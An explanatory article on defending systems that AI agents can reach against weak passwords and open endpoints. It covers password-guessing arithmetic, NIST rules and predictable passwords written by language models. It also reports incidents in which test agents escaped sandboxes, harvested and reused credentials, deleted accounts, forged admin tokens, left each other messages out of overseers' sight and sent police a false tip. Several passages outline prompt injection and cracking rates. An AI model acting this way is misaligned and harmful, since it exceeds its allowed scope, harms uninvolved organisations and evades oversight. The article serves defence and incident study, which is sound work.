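# Securing systems that AI agents can reach against weak passwords and open endpoints

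## What an agent can reach, and what makes a system easy to enter

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or network requests, over many steps. It runs a command, reads the result and runs the next command, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to act on it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the American standards institute, defines an agent similarly, as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Some of those tools come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

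Companies use agents to review code, search records and fill in forms. This work requires a connection to other computers, which usually lets the agent reach much more than the task requires. In 2026, agents entered systems whose owners had no dealings with them, often by old methods. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such break-ins during tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The techniques included "exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints".

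### How one request leads to the next

An endpoint is an address where a system accepts requests, such as a web page, a database port, or a route in an API (the interface that one program offers to another). An agent with a network tool sends a request to an endpoint, the scaffolding returns the reply to the model as text, and the model uses that text to write the next request.

In a hypothetical case, a resident asks an agent for a town's building permits from 1962. The agent checks which addresses on the town's website respond and finds a search page. The search fails with an error message that names the database behind the page. The agent then tries to connect to that database directly, on the default port for such databases. If the database accepts the connection, the agent gets the permits, and very likely the rest of the town's records too. Nothing was wrong with the resident's request,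 and it didn't ask the agent to go around the search page, but each step the agent took was a plausible response to the previous result.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, agents generally work towards an outcome even when the objective is loosely defined, adapt to the results they get, and in some cases create other agents to do parts of the job.

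Something close to the invented case seems to have happened to Library and Archives Canada. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported a failed hacking attempt there by an agent seeking public records. The agent made 899 searches for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them carried attack payloads, meaning text written to bring out a flaw in the search function (The Canadian Press, *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada*, 2026). According to Sabin's *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (2026), the agent had run into obstacles and tested for vulnerabilities as another way to get the records. The researchers worked from a web archive and a public dataset, and they do not say with confidence whose agent it was, so its purpose is inferred from the queries.

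### Meant to use, able to contact, able to enter

A system is reachable if an agent can send it a request, whether or not anyone intended the agent to have that access. People who give an agent access tend to think only of the systems the task requires, but the agent's tools usually let it reach many more. An agent with an unrestricted internet connection can reach practically every public website, and often the printers, file shares and databases on the same office network.

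An agent may also turn to someone else's system simply because the one it was meant to use is unavailable. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which a model was told to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, but the real government website was reachable, and the model submitted the form there. Anthropic attributes such cases to persistence: a model that cannot finish a task as instructed looks for a workaround instead of stopping to ask.

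Instructions only partly limit what an agent can reach. An agent's scope is the stated list of systems it may touch and actions it may take, but stating that scope in a prompt does not close a network connection. Another Claude model in the same report was forbidden to log in, create accounts or make purchases, among other actions. The list did not include submitting forms, and the model used one to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide.

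Technical restrictions can leave the same kind of gap if they cover only one route. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a company whose MCP connection appeared to keep an AI assistant away from internal documentation. An employee asked whether an API token would provide another way in, and it did.

An agent can also have indirect reach, which is access it gains through another system or with credentials it finds there. (A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate.) In TechRadar's other case, an engineer told a coding assistant to examine some software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a configuration file for one access token. The same file held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.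 The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks. Nothing indicates that it used the extra credentials, but from the first reading it had what it needed to enter several systems unrelated to the task. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product observed the sessions.

An agent need not even read a credential to benefit from it. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, models an agent as a tuple

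A = (M, T, E, P)

where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority available to the agent. The trouble starts when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires, because every tool call then carries the surplus. Goel's term for authority that comes with the environment is "ambient authority": a command that an agent runs inside a cloud machine can use whatever keys that machine holds. Build pipelines, the automated processes that test new code and install it, extend P further. An agent may sit in a tightly restricted container and still be able to start a pipeline that runs with production passwords. Restricting E alone, in other words, can leave most of P in place.

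### The four basic weaknesses

Two checks determine whether an agent can enter a system it can reach. Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorization checks whether that requester may take the requested action. Either check may be missing, and a credential may be too easy to guess or find.

A weak credential is one that an outsider can guess, including a manufacturer's default that nobody changed, such as "admin" as both username and password on a home router. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes a criminal's agent that reported reaching what researchers described as millions of patient records through a database that still used default credentials. It is unclear whether anyone confirmed this with the victim. Many systems lock an account after several failed attempts, but password spraying avoids the lock by trying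 a few common passwords on many accounts, staying under the limit on each.

An exposed credential is one that someone has left where others can read it, such as a password on a note stuck to a monitor. Even a strong credential can be exposed. Agents often come across credentials in configuration files, as in TechRadar's case, because reading files is a large part of what coding agents do.

Missing authentication means that a system does not check who is making a request. An open endpoint serves data or performs actions without this check, as when a home security camera shows its picture to anyone who types in its address. Many endpoints, such as public websites, are open on purpose. The weakness lies in serving something that the owner did not mean to publish. Attackers make this mistake too. Researchers discovered the telecom attack because the attacker had left the agent's working directory,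 with more than 70 session transcripts, open to the internet.

When authorization is missing, a system verifies who a user is but doesn't check what that user is allowed to do. For example, a customer logs in to an online shop, opens an order whose address ends in 1041, changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's order. An Australian gym-booking system may have had this kind of fault. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant removed another customer from a waiting list there. Owners also create the problem by granting too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a calendar bot that can access everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions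 its task needs.

Of the four openings on this list, a long password helps only against guessing. An agent can copy a forty-character key from a file as quickly as a four-character one, and an open endpoint requires no password at all. In the online shop, the password worked when the customer logged in, but the shop failed to make a check afterwards, so an intruder could register an account with a strong password and still exploit the fault. A company can therefore enforce a strict password policy and remain easy to enter, since an intruder needs only one opening.

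### Why the agent's purpose matters little to the owner

A server receives an address, some data and perhaps a credential, but no reliable indication of why the sender wants a reply. If several agents send the same request to an unprotected database, it will return the same records to all of them, whatever led each agent to send it.

Some of these agents belong to criminals. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured one agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the agent was designed to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. It searched for exposed endpoints of AI models and MCP servers to run its own work at the owner's expense. The honeypot did not execute the attacker's tools, so this is evidence of the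 agent's purpose, not of any damage.

Other agents work for honest users but follow instructions that someone else has planted, a technique called prompt injection. Goel gives the example of a README file, the introductory document in a software project, that suggests shell commands as part of the code analysis. The agent runs them, and they send the machine's keys to an outside address. A third group has neither a criminal owner nor planted instructions, as seems to have been the case with the divorce records. NIST's list of risks includes this group, separating uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat from models misled by hostile data or fitted with a backdoor.

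Goel also ran a small experiment in which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 worked through four synthetic scenarios, ten times each without defences and ten times with them. The agent followed planted instructions in nine of ten undefended runs, and a content filter reduced that only to five. It exposed secrets in all ten runs when the environment contained them, and in none after Goel cleared them from the environment. With one model and ten runs per condition, the experiment is too small to show much about how often such failures happen in practice. But it illustrates why removing a weakness from the system is likely to work better than improving the agent. Unlike the filter, clearing the secrets did not depend on distinguishing hostile text from legitimate text.

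McKerchar's *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, written for the security company Sophos, discusses the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's test agents entered the AI platform Hugging Face. He argues that it "matters surprisingly little" whether a human or an AI is connecting, and that the same warning signals catch both. His claim about how intruders get in is well supported, but his claim about warning signals is weaker. He acknowledges that the Hugging Face intrusion was loud, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about break-ins by its own models had not noticed them.

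An intruder's purpose affects what happens after entry. A thief sells the customer table, while an agent working on a task may read one row and leave, or stop when it recognises that the system is real. But the owner of an open database can't control which of them gets in first.

### What an agent changes, and what it does not

Automated probing of the internet is much older than AI agents. A conventional scanner sends a fixed list of probes to one address after another and compares the replies with a fixed list of known faults. It is cheap to run and can work around the clock, but it cannot interpret a reply that its author did not foresee. A skilled person can make sense of an unfamiliar error message, but needs rest and pay and can attend to only a few targets at once. This gave small organisations some protection, because scanners could not interpret their odd, home-made systems, which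 were seldom worth a skilled person's time.

An agent can interpret unfamiliar replies at a cost closer to a scanner's. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could observe one criminal campaign because the hacker's control panel was itself exposed. The hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The agents tried more than 1,200 websites and entered over 100, and a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. At that rate, 100 break-ins done one at a time would take more than three months. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the campaign had lasted less than a month, so the agents must have worked on several sites at once. Fagerland estimated that running the models cost roughly $5,000, or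 about $50 per break-in and $4 per site tried. Even if the true figure was several times higher, the cost of spending a day on an obscure website would still have fallen sharply.

An agent's ability to adapt is clearest when something blocks it. In the telecom attack, security software stopped one of the agent's exploits and later one of its tools for tunnelling traffic out of the network. The agent changed its approach without direction from its operator and wrote a replacement for the tool, whereas a fixed scanner would have recorded a failure and moved on.

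The techniques have changed much less. Jack Cable, a co-founder of the security company Corridor and one of the researchers behind the Canadian findings, told Sabin that the attempts his group saw were "quite limited, quite rudimentary" and that defenders have known about these classes of vulnerability for decades. Symantec's researchers likewise found that the agent they captured combined known techniques in a new way.

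Fagerland would not accept this as a general description. After failing against one large company's main application, the agents he watched searched digital records for related infrastructure, found a public control panel, and worked out over hours of trial and error how to make it run their commands. The Hugging Face intrusion began with a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw. Agents can evidently carry out difficult attacks, so removing all four basic weaknesses does not make a system safe from every agent. But an agent that finds a default password doesn't need a zero-day, and an endpoint that requires a strong credential rejects every request without one, however many the agent sends.

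## How password strength works against an automated guesser

How strong a password must be depends on how many guesses an intruder can make and in what order. The arithmetic is mostly the same for AI agents as for people, since an agent with a command line can write the same guessing script a person would.

### Counting the possible passwords

Suppose a password has L characters, each drawn at random from an alphabet of A characters. There are then N = A^L possible passwords, and a guesser who tries them all finds the right one after N attempts at worst and about half as many on average. Because N soon becomes unwieldy, engineers usually give its logarithm to base 2, the entropy in bits:

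H = log₂ N = L × log₂ A

Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a random lower-case letter has about 4.7.

Eight random lower-case letters give 26⁸ possibilities, or about 2.1 × 10¹¹ (37.6 bits). At 10¹⁰ guesses a second, a guesser can try them all in about 21 seconds. Fifteen letters give about 1.7 × 10²¹ possibilities (70.5 bits), which take about 5,300 years at the same rate. Adding length helps more than mixing in other kinds of character. Eight random characters from a set of 70 that includes capitals, digits and some symbols take only about 16 hours.

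### Why entropy misleads for passwords that people choose

People do not draw their passwords at random, so some passwords are far commoner than others. The general formula for entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, allows for this:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of accounts that use the most common password, p₂ the share that use the second most common, and so on. If all N passwords are equally common, the formula reduces to log₂ N. Otherwise, the result can be badly misleading. If half of a company's staff used "123456" and the other half used random 128-bit strings, the entropy would be 65 bits, nearly that of 14 random letters. But an attacker who tried "123456" first would get into half the accounts.

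Bonneau's *The science of guessing* explains why Shannon entropy is a poor measure of password strength. It corresponds to the number of questions an attacker would need if each question could cover a whole set of passwords ("is it one of these thousand?"), but a login tests only one password at a time. The average number of guesses is no better, because a few users with extremely strong passwords dominate it. Among the 32 million passwords that leaked from the gaming website RockYou in 2009, about twenty seem to have been random 128-bit strings. Those alone push the average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, even though no real attacker would keep guessing that long to get into the last twenty accounts.

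Bonneau therefore measures how many accounts fall to an attacker who makes a fixed number of guesses at each, starting with the commonest password. For β guesses the success rate is simply

λ = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β

Bonneau measured password strength for 69.3 million Yahoo users, with the company's cooperation, using data collected over 48 hours in May 2011. The collection software scrambled each password with a secret key, which the design required the team to destroy before the analysis, so he could count how often a password occurred without learning what it was. The most common password was used by 1.08% of users. Bonneau's rule of thumb is that ten guesses per account open around 1% of accounts, about the same as against random 10-bit strings. His more exact figure of 9.1 bits implies 1.8%. An attacker with unlimited guesses who wants to open half of all accounts faces the equivalent of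 roughly 20 bits, or about a million possibilities.

These passwords are fifteen years old, and Yahoo placed few restrictions on them. Bonneau acknowledges that a stricter policy might produce much better ones. But he found surprisingly little difference between groups of users. Those who had stored a payment card avoided the very weakest passwords somewhat more often but otherwise chose no better ones. A login form with a six-character minimum and a strength meter made the passwords almost no more resistant to online guessing.

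Guessing programs have become better at trying likely passwords first. *PassGPT+* (2026) describes a program built by taking a general language model and training it further on leaked passwords. It significantly outperformed PassGPT, an earlier program trained only on leaked passwords. Such improvements matter most to someone who can make millions of guesses, because the best first ten guesses are already well known.

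### A live login and a stolen file

When an intruder guesses passwords against a live login, every guess goes to the owner's server, which can slow the guessing down or stop it. If the server stops accepting guesses after 100 failures, the intruder's chance of finding a password of eight random letters is about one in two billion. That chance is already so small that using fifteen random letters adds no practical protection against this kind of guessing. A password from the top of Bonneau's list, however, would be guessed within the first few attempts.

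A well-run service stores hashes instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. At login, the service hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the password file can test guesses the same way without contacting the server, as fast as their hardware allows. Services therefore add a salt, a random value for each account that forces the attacker to repeat the work for every account, and they should choose a hash function that is deliberately slow.

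Guessing speed depends heavily on the hash function. Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes* gives a rate of 219.5 billion guesses a second for one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, against MD5, an old and fast hash. For bcrypt, a slow hash, maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses a second on the same model of card in *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a post on the forum of the password-recovery tool Hashcat. The bcrypt figure is one user's measurement at one setting, but the MD5 rate is about 22 million times higher, so a modest error in either figure would change little. The table uses both rates to show how long it would take to try every possibility for each of the two random passwords.

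| Random lower-case letters | Chance of success within 100 tries at a login | Stolen MD5 hash, one card | Stolen bcrypt hash, one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1 second | 8 months |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 240 years | 5 billion years |

A slow hash gives much less protection to passwords that people choose. At 9,900 guesses a second, the million guesses in Bonneau's estimate take under two minutes per account. He concludes that no practical amount of repeated hashing can stop an attacker who has the file of hashed passwords from getting into a large number of accounts.

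The security company Kaspersky examined 231 million different passwords leaked between 2023 and 2026, and its *World Password Day* (2026) reports that 68% of them can be cracked within a day. Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute*, which describes the test with one RTX 5090 and MD5 hashes, puts the share at 60% within an hour and nearly half within a minute. Radar Tecnológico's *60% of leaked passwords crack in under an hour* reports that more than a fifth of the 15-character passwords could be cracked in under a minute. Kaspersky has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a password manager, and MD5 is close to the worst case because it is a fast hash. Passwords that criminals post in readable form may also be weaker than average, because strong ones are more likely to remain hashes. The percentages are a poor estimate for a service that uses a slow hash, but they show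 that a 15-character password chosen by a person can be much weaker than a random one.

The hardware that AI models run on gives an agent no special advantage in cracking passwords. Tom's Hardware reports in *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* that the security company Specops compared the RTX 5090, a gaming card, with two data-centre chips costing around $30,000, and the gaming card cracked passwords faster.

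*Pushing on String*, an article on password policy for companies, roughly estimates that a live login might face up to 10⁶ guesses per account and that an attacker with a stolen file will make at least 10¹⁴. A password that survives a million guesses but not a hundred trillion is stronger than it needs to be for a login and too weak for a stolen file, so extra strength within that range achieves nothing. A password of eight random letters, which has 2.1 × 10¹¹ possibilities, is in this range. Many passwords at Carnegie Mellon University were too, although the university required at least eight characters and all four character types, and 48% could be guessed within 10¹⁴ attempts. The upper limit of the range depends heavily on the hash. One RTX 5090 makes 10¹⁴ guesses in about eight minutes against MD5 but would need about 320 years against bcrypt at the forum user's rate.

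*An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) found that offline attacks, which require a copy of the password file, were possible in far fewer circumstances than people generally believed, and in only a minority of the breaches that had recently been reported. The paper predates AI agents, but an agent that comes across a stranger's login page still has to guess passwords online, and it needs to get into some other part of the system before it can copy a password file.

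### One common password tried on many accounts

Password spraying never reaches a limit of 100 failures per account, and its chance of success grows with the number of accounts. If a share p of users have the password that the intruder tries, and n is the number of accounts, the chance of opening at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of people use a particular password, an automated guesser that tries it once on each of a company's 5,000 accounts has about a 99% chance of getting into at least one. The chance that a single account does not use the password is 0.999, so the chance that none of the 5,000 do is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. On average, the guesser gets into five accounts, and each of the others records only one failed login.

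The assumed 0.1% is low compared with the Yahoo data, where the most popular password accounted for at least 0.14% of users in every group Bonneau examined, whatever their age or language. At the overall figure of 1.08%, about 425 accounts would be enough for the same 99% chance. An intruder also needs to know very little about the account holders. Bonneau compared a single worldwide list of popular passwords with lists tailored to each group, and using the worldwide list never reduced the attacker's efficiency by more than a factor of 2.2.

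The intruder needs a list of valid usernames, and a server that monitors failed logins across all its accounts may detect 5,000 in an hour. Slower spraying, or spraying from many addresses, is harder to detect. One account can be enough for serious damage. *Pushing on String* estimates that an intruder with a tenth of a corporate network's accounts, and probably with far fewer, can reach nearly everything on it. If that is right, the strength of the best passwords hardly matters to the company, because an intruder will guess the weakest ones first.

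### The chance that one of many systems is weak

The same formula works for systems in place of accounts. Let p be the chance that a given system has a weakness the intruder will find, and n the number of systems tried. If one system in 9,000 is weak and an agent tries 9,000 of them, roughly the number of targets that one agent scanned in a run at an AI developer, then

1 − (1 − 1/9,000)^9,000 ≈ 63%

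An agent is more likely than not to get in somewhere, even though on average 8,999 systems out of 9,000 are sound. A small organisation faces the same problem. If it has 20 systems, each with a 1% chance of being weak, the chance that at least one is weak is about 18%.

The formula assumes that weaknesses occur independently across systems, which is seldom true. An administrator who leaves the default password on one router has probably left it on the others, and copies of a faulty server image all have the same fault. Suppose the 9,000 systems consist of 90 batches of 100 identical machines, and each batch has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being entirely weak and is otherwise entirely sound. The chance that the agent finds any way in then drops from 63% to about 1%. The average number of weak machines is still one, but if the agent finds a way in, it can enter a hundred machines.

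Independence also fails once the agent is inside, because credentials it finds on the first system may open the second, even if the second would have withstood an attack from outside. The value of p is also seldom known precisely, and it depends on what the agent tries. Nearly any attack works against a database with no password, while an obscure software flaw is a weakness only if the agent can find it. The 63% is best read as an illustration of how quickly small risks add up, not as a forecast for any real scan.

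### What NIST requires

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of SP 800-63B-4, sets out the current American standard for passwords. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is all a user needs to log in, or at least eight if the user must also present a second factor, such as a code from a phone. An earlier draft, quoted by Schneier in *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, required eight characters and only recommended 15. According to Rolling Thunder Security's summary of the changes, the final version dates from 2025, and the previous revision, from 2017, had a minimum of eight.

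NIST lets a service allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account before it disables the password, and the service may set a lower limit. NIST chose 100 to balance security against the trouble of locking people out. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at a six-digit one-time code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

Services must also compare each new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones, and reject any match. They must salt and hash the passwords they store, using hashing that is as slow as is practical. They may force people to change passwords only when there is evidence of a compromise, not on a schedule.

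NIST no longer allows composition rules, such as requiring a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, and now relies mainly on length. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that users respond to such rules predictably. Someone who would have chosen "password" chooses "Password1", and then "Password1!" if the site requires a symbol. Each step greatly increases the number of theoretically possible passwords, but the attacker only has to add these two to a list of guesses. A 2006 NIST guideline tried to estimate a password's entropy from its length and character types. *Testing metrics for password creation policies* compared that method with simulated attacks on real leaked passwords, more than 32 million of them in the largest set, and Bonneau cites the work as evidence that such estimates predict cracking poorly.

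If the limit on failures counts each account separately, it does nothing against spraying, and the main defence is a blocklist that removes the passwords an intruder would try first. NIST advises against very long blocklists, arguing that the limit on attempts already restricts an online attacker. That argument is sound for one account but weaker for a large organisation. If 0.01% of people use a certain password, trying it once on each of 5,000 accounts has a 39% chance of success, and trying ten such passwords on each account raises the chance to about 99%. An organisation with many accounts therefore has some reason to keep a longer blocklist than NIST's argument suggests.

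### Passwords that language models write

An agent that sets up a database usually has to give it a password, and the person who asked for the database may never think about the password. The agent can call a random generator, or the language model can write something that looks random. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the AI security company Irregular, tested the strength of passwords that language models write themselves. Irregular gave the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times each to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, using a new conversation each time.

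Claude's 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the letter v, and almost half of Gemini's began with K or k. Ordinary strength checkers missed these patterns because they score each password by its appearance, without information about what else the model would have written. Several rated a password from Claude at around 100 bits, and one estimated that cracking it would take centuries.

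Irregular estimated the entropy of passwords generated by language models in two ways. For Claude, it counted how often each character appeared in each position, which gave about 27 bits for a 16-character password, compared with 98 bits for a random one. For GPT-5.2, it used the probabilities the model assigned to each next character, which gave about 20 bits for a 20-character password, compared with more than 120 bits for a random one. At one position, the model assigned a 99.7% probability to the character 2.

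Even those figures probably overstate the protection against guessing, for the reason Bonneau gives. If Claude produces its most common password 36% of the time, an intruder who tries that password first succeeds in 36% of cases, so the protection against a single guess is about 1.5 bits. This result holds only for the conditions of Irregular's test, which used one prompt, a small sample and a connection without Claude's usual background instructions. Irregular reports no break-in that relied on such a password. The intruder would also have to suspect that a particular model had written the password. This is plausible, because a search of the code-sharing site GitHub for password fragments typical of these models returned dozens of results.

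Models, and versions of the same model, differ in how they produce passwords. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) found that each model it tested had its own patterns, and that the older models Dolly, LLaMa and Falcon wrote more of the weak passwords. In Irregular's tests, the coding agent Claude Code usually let the model write the password when running on Opus 4.5, but usually called a random generator when running on Opus 4.6. Changing "generate" to "suggest" in the request was enough to make Opus 4.6 write the password itself. Some agents often used a random password when asked for a "secure" database server, but could use one the model had made up when the request was plainer.

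Raising a language model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely outputs more frequent, does not solve the problem. At the highest temperature available for Claude, its most frequent password still appeared twice in ten attempts. Language models work by predicting which character is likely to come next, but a good password needs characters that nobody can predict.

A cryptographic random generator draws each character independently and with equal probability. The formula N = A^L then applies again, and 16 characters from an alphabet of 70 have 98 bits of entropy. An agent with command-line access can call such a generator in one line, for example with `openssl rand`. Irregular recommends telling agents to do so, but prefers technical controls that prevent or replace passwords written by the model. That preference seems right, given how much depended on a single word in the prompt.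 OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026) also reports the advice to change any such passwords already in use.

### Credentials that nobody has to guess

This arithmetic assumes the intruder does not already have the password. A leaked password works on the first attempt, so a limit of 100 failed attempts does not stop the intruder, and a slow hash protects only the service's own copy. NIST notes that phishing and keystroke-logging software capture a long, complex password as easily as a simple one.

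Several of the passwords in Irregular's examples were stored in plain text in configuration files that coding agents had written. If the agents had called a random generator, those passwords would have been practically impossible to guess, but another agent that opened the files could still have read them.

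## Break-ins during AI developers' own tests and training

AI developers keep transcripts of their agents' tests that record every command an agent ran and often its written reasoning, so a break-in during a test leaves a fuller record than most intrusions. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. OpenAI had announced nine days earlier that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs.

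In each run, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a common form of security training. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve secret information, the flag. Irregular, the company behind the study of model-written passwords, supplied the test environment. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

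### A real company with a fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a certain user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely in its longer report of 9 September, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose web application was on the public internet. Within 50 actions it had downloaded the email addresses of all 433 users. It then read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories, and stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

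The same mistake occurred with the same company in three other runs of the exercise. Over the four runs, the model obtained credentials for the company's application and infrastructure and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the three incidents. It is unclear how the model got in, because Anthropic mentions only vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure, and its statement about weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints covers all three incidents together. The model was apparently not the first intruder, since it found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

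### Credentials on a debug page

An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, entered outsiders' systems while searching for its missing target. The target machine ran for only 24 hours and shut down while the model was still working. The model then scanned about 9,000 targets, including the network addresses around the missing machine. It mistook the machines that answered for other competitors' targets, but they had nothing to do with the exercise.

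One company's application had a debug page exposed as an open endpoint. Programmers use such pages to see what a program is doing, and the pages often display its settings, including any passwords and keys. The model used two old, well-known techniques. It read credentials from the debug page, and it used SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a search box, on a site that passes the text straight to its database.

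The model used the tokens and passwords it had collected to enter neighbouring machines and their cloud accounts, download files and install a script for controlling a machine remotely. It stopped about 470 actions after it began breaking in, when it recognised the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope.

By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. They learned of them only because Anthropic, whose AI model had broken in, had kept transcripts and searched them.

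### Passwords and keys found along the way

Claude Mythos 5 broke into the database of a security company it had not set out to attack. The model had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic believes that all fifteen were scanners run by security companies to check new packages. One scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Database credentials should not be kept on a machine that runs unknown code by design, and this is a clear example of what Goel calls ambient authority.

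In August, Anthropic reviewed a set of transcripts that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had cut itself off from its target machine by giving that machine an address that conflicted with another's. The model identified the task as impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the test software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found a way onto the internet and a stranger's machine that it could access. A password in a file on that machine gave the model administrator rights. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model used up its text allowance. Anthropic does not explain what first let the model onto the machine.

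### The credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents used more advanced techniques, but they too depended on credentials that people had shared or left exposed. In July 2026 they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They escaped the isolated test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software it relied on. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

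The agents needed software packages for their work, so OpenAI had given many workloads (separate test or training jobs) the same credential for an internal package store. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The shared credential let each agent write where the others could read, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. A shared credential is also hard to revoke, because revoking it for one workload cuts off all of them. In late June, agents exploited a flaw that let them use the shared credential to obtain an administrator's credential. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave notes in the store.

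On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on the platform. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the credentials on the message board, where agents in later tests could find them. Agents in training had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May and found six more on 26 May, although OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July intrusion.

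The 14 credentials belonged to ordinary users, and the agents still had to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to get further. But even an ordinary user's leaked credential can be valuable to an agent, because it saves the agent from having to register an account. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 needed more than 1,300 actions between settling on its plan and publishing the package, and it used many of them to look for an email address and a phone number to register with.

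Once inside, the agents collected stronger credentials from Hugging Face's servers, including ones for its private network, cloud accounts and code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents also used systems belonging to bystanders. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running an application whose endpoint required no login. An agent exploited the application, took control of the customer's container and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. On another service, which OpenAI does not name, agents had a credential that one user had exposed publicly, and from 9 to 13 July they stored stolen credentials and attack files in that user's account.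 Neither the application nor the account contained the answers the agents were looking for, and the agents used them simply because they were easy to enter.

On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found material for a signing key in the package store's cache. Earlier agents had left it there, in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. A system uses a signing key to mark tokens as genuine, so whoever holds the key can make new ones. The agents made an administrator's token, and the store accepted it. Deleting the earlier intruders' accounts would not have prevented this, because the key was still valid and the cache was still open.

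Unlike the organisations Anthropic contacted, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and it disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had received an alert about its agents' activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, when it found stolen credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them.

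The design of the test probably contributed to the break-ins. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Three of Anthropic's four incidents likewise began when a model could not reach its target or find the flag there.

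### Tokens and forms on government websites

Anthropic identified its own models as the source of the American cases it disclosed on 9 October, whereas the source of the attempt on Library and Archives Canada is not known. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents, some on the websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic withholds the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot check most of these cases.

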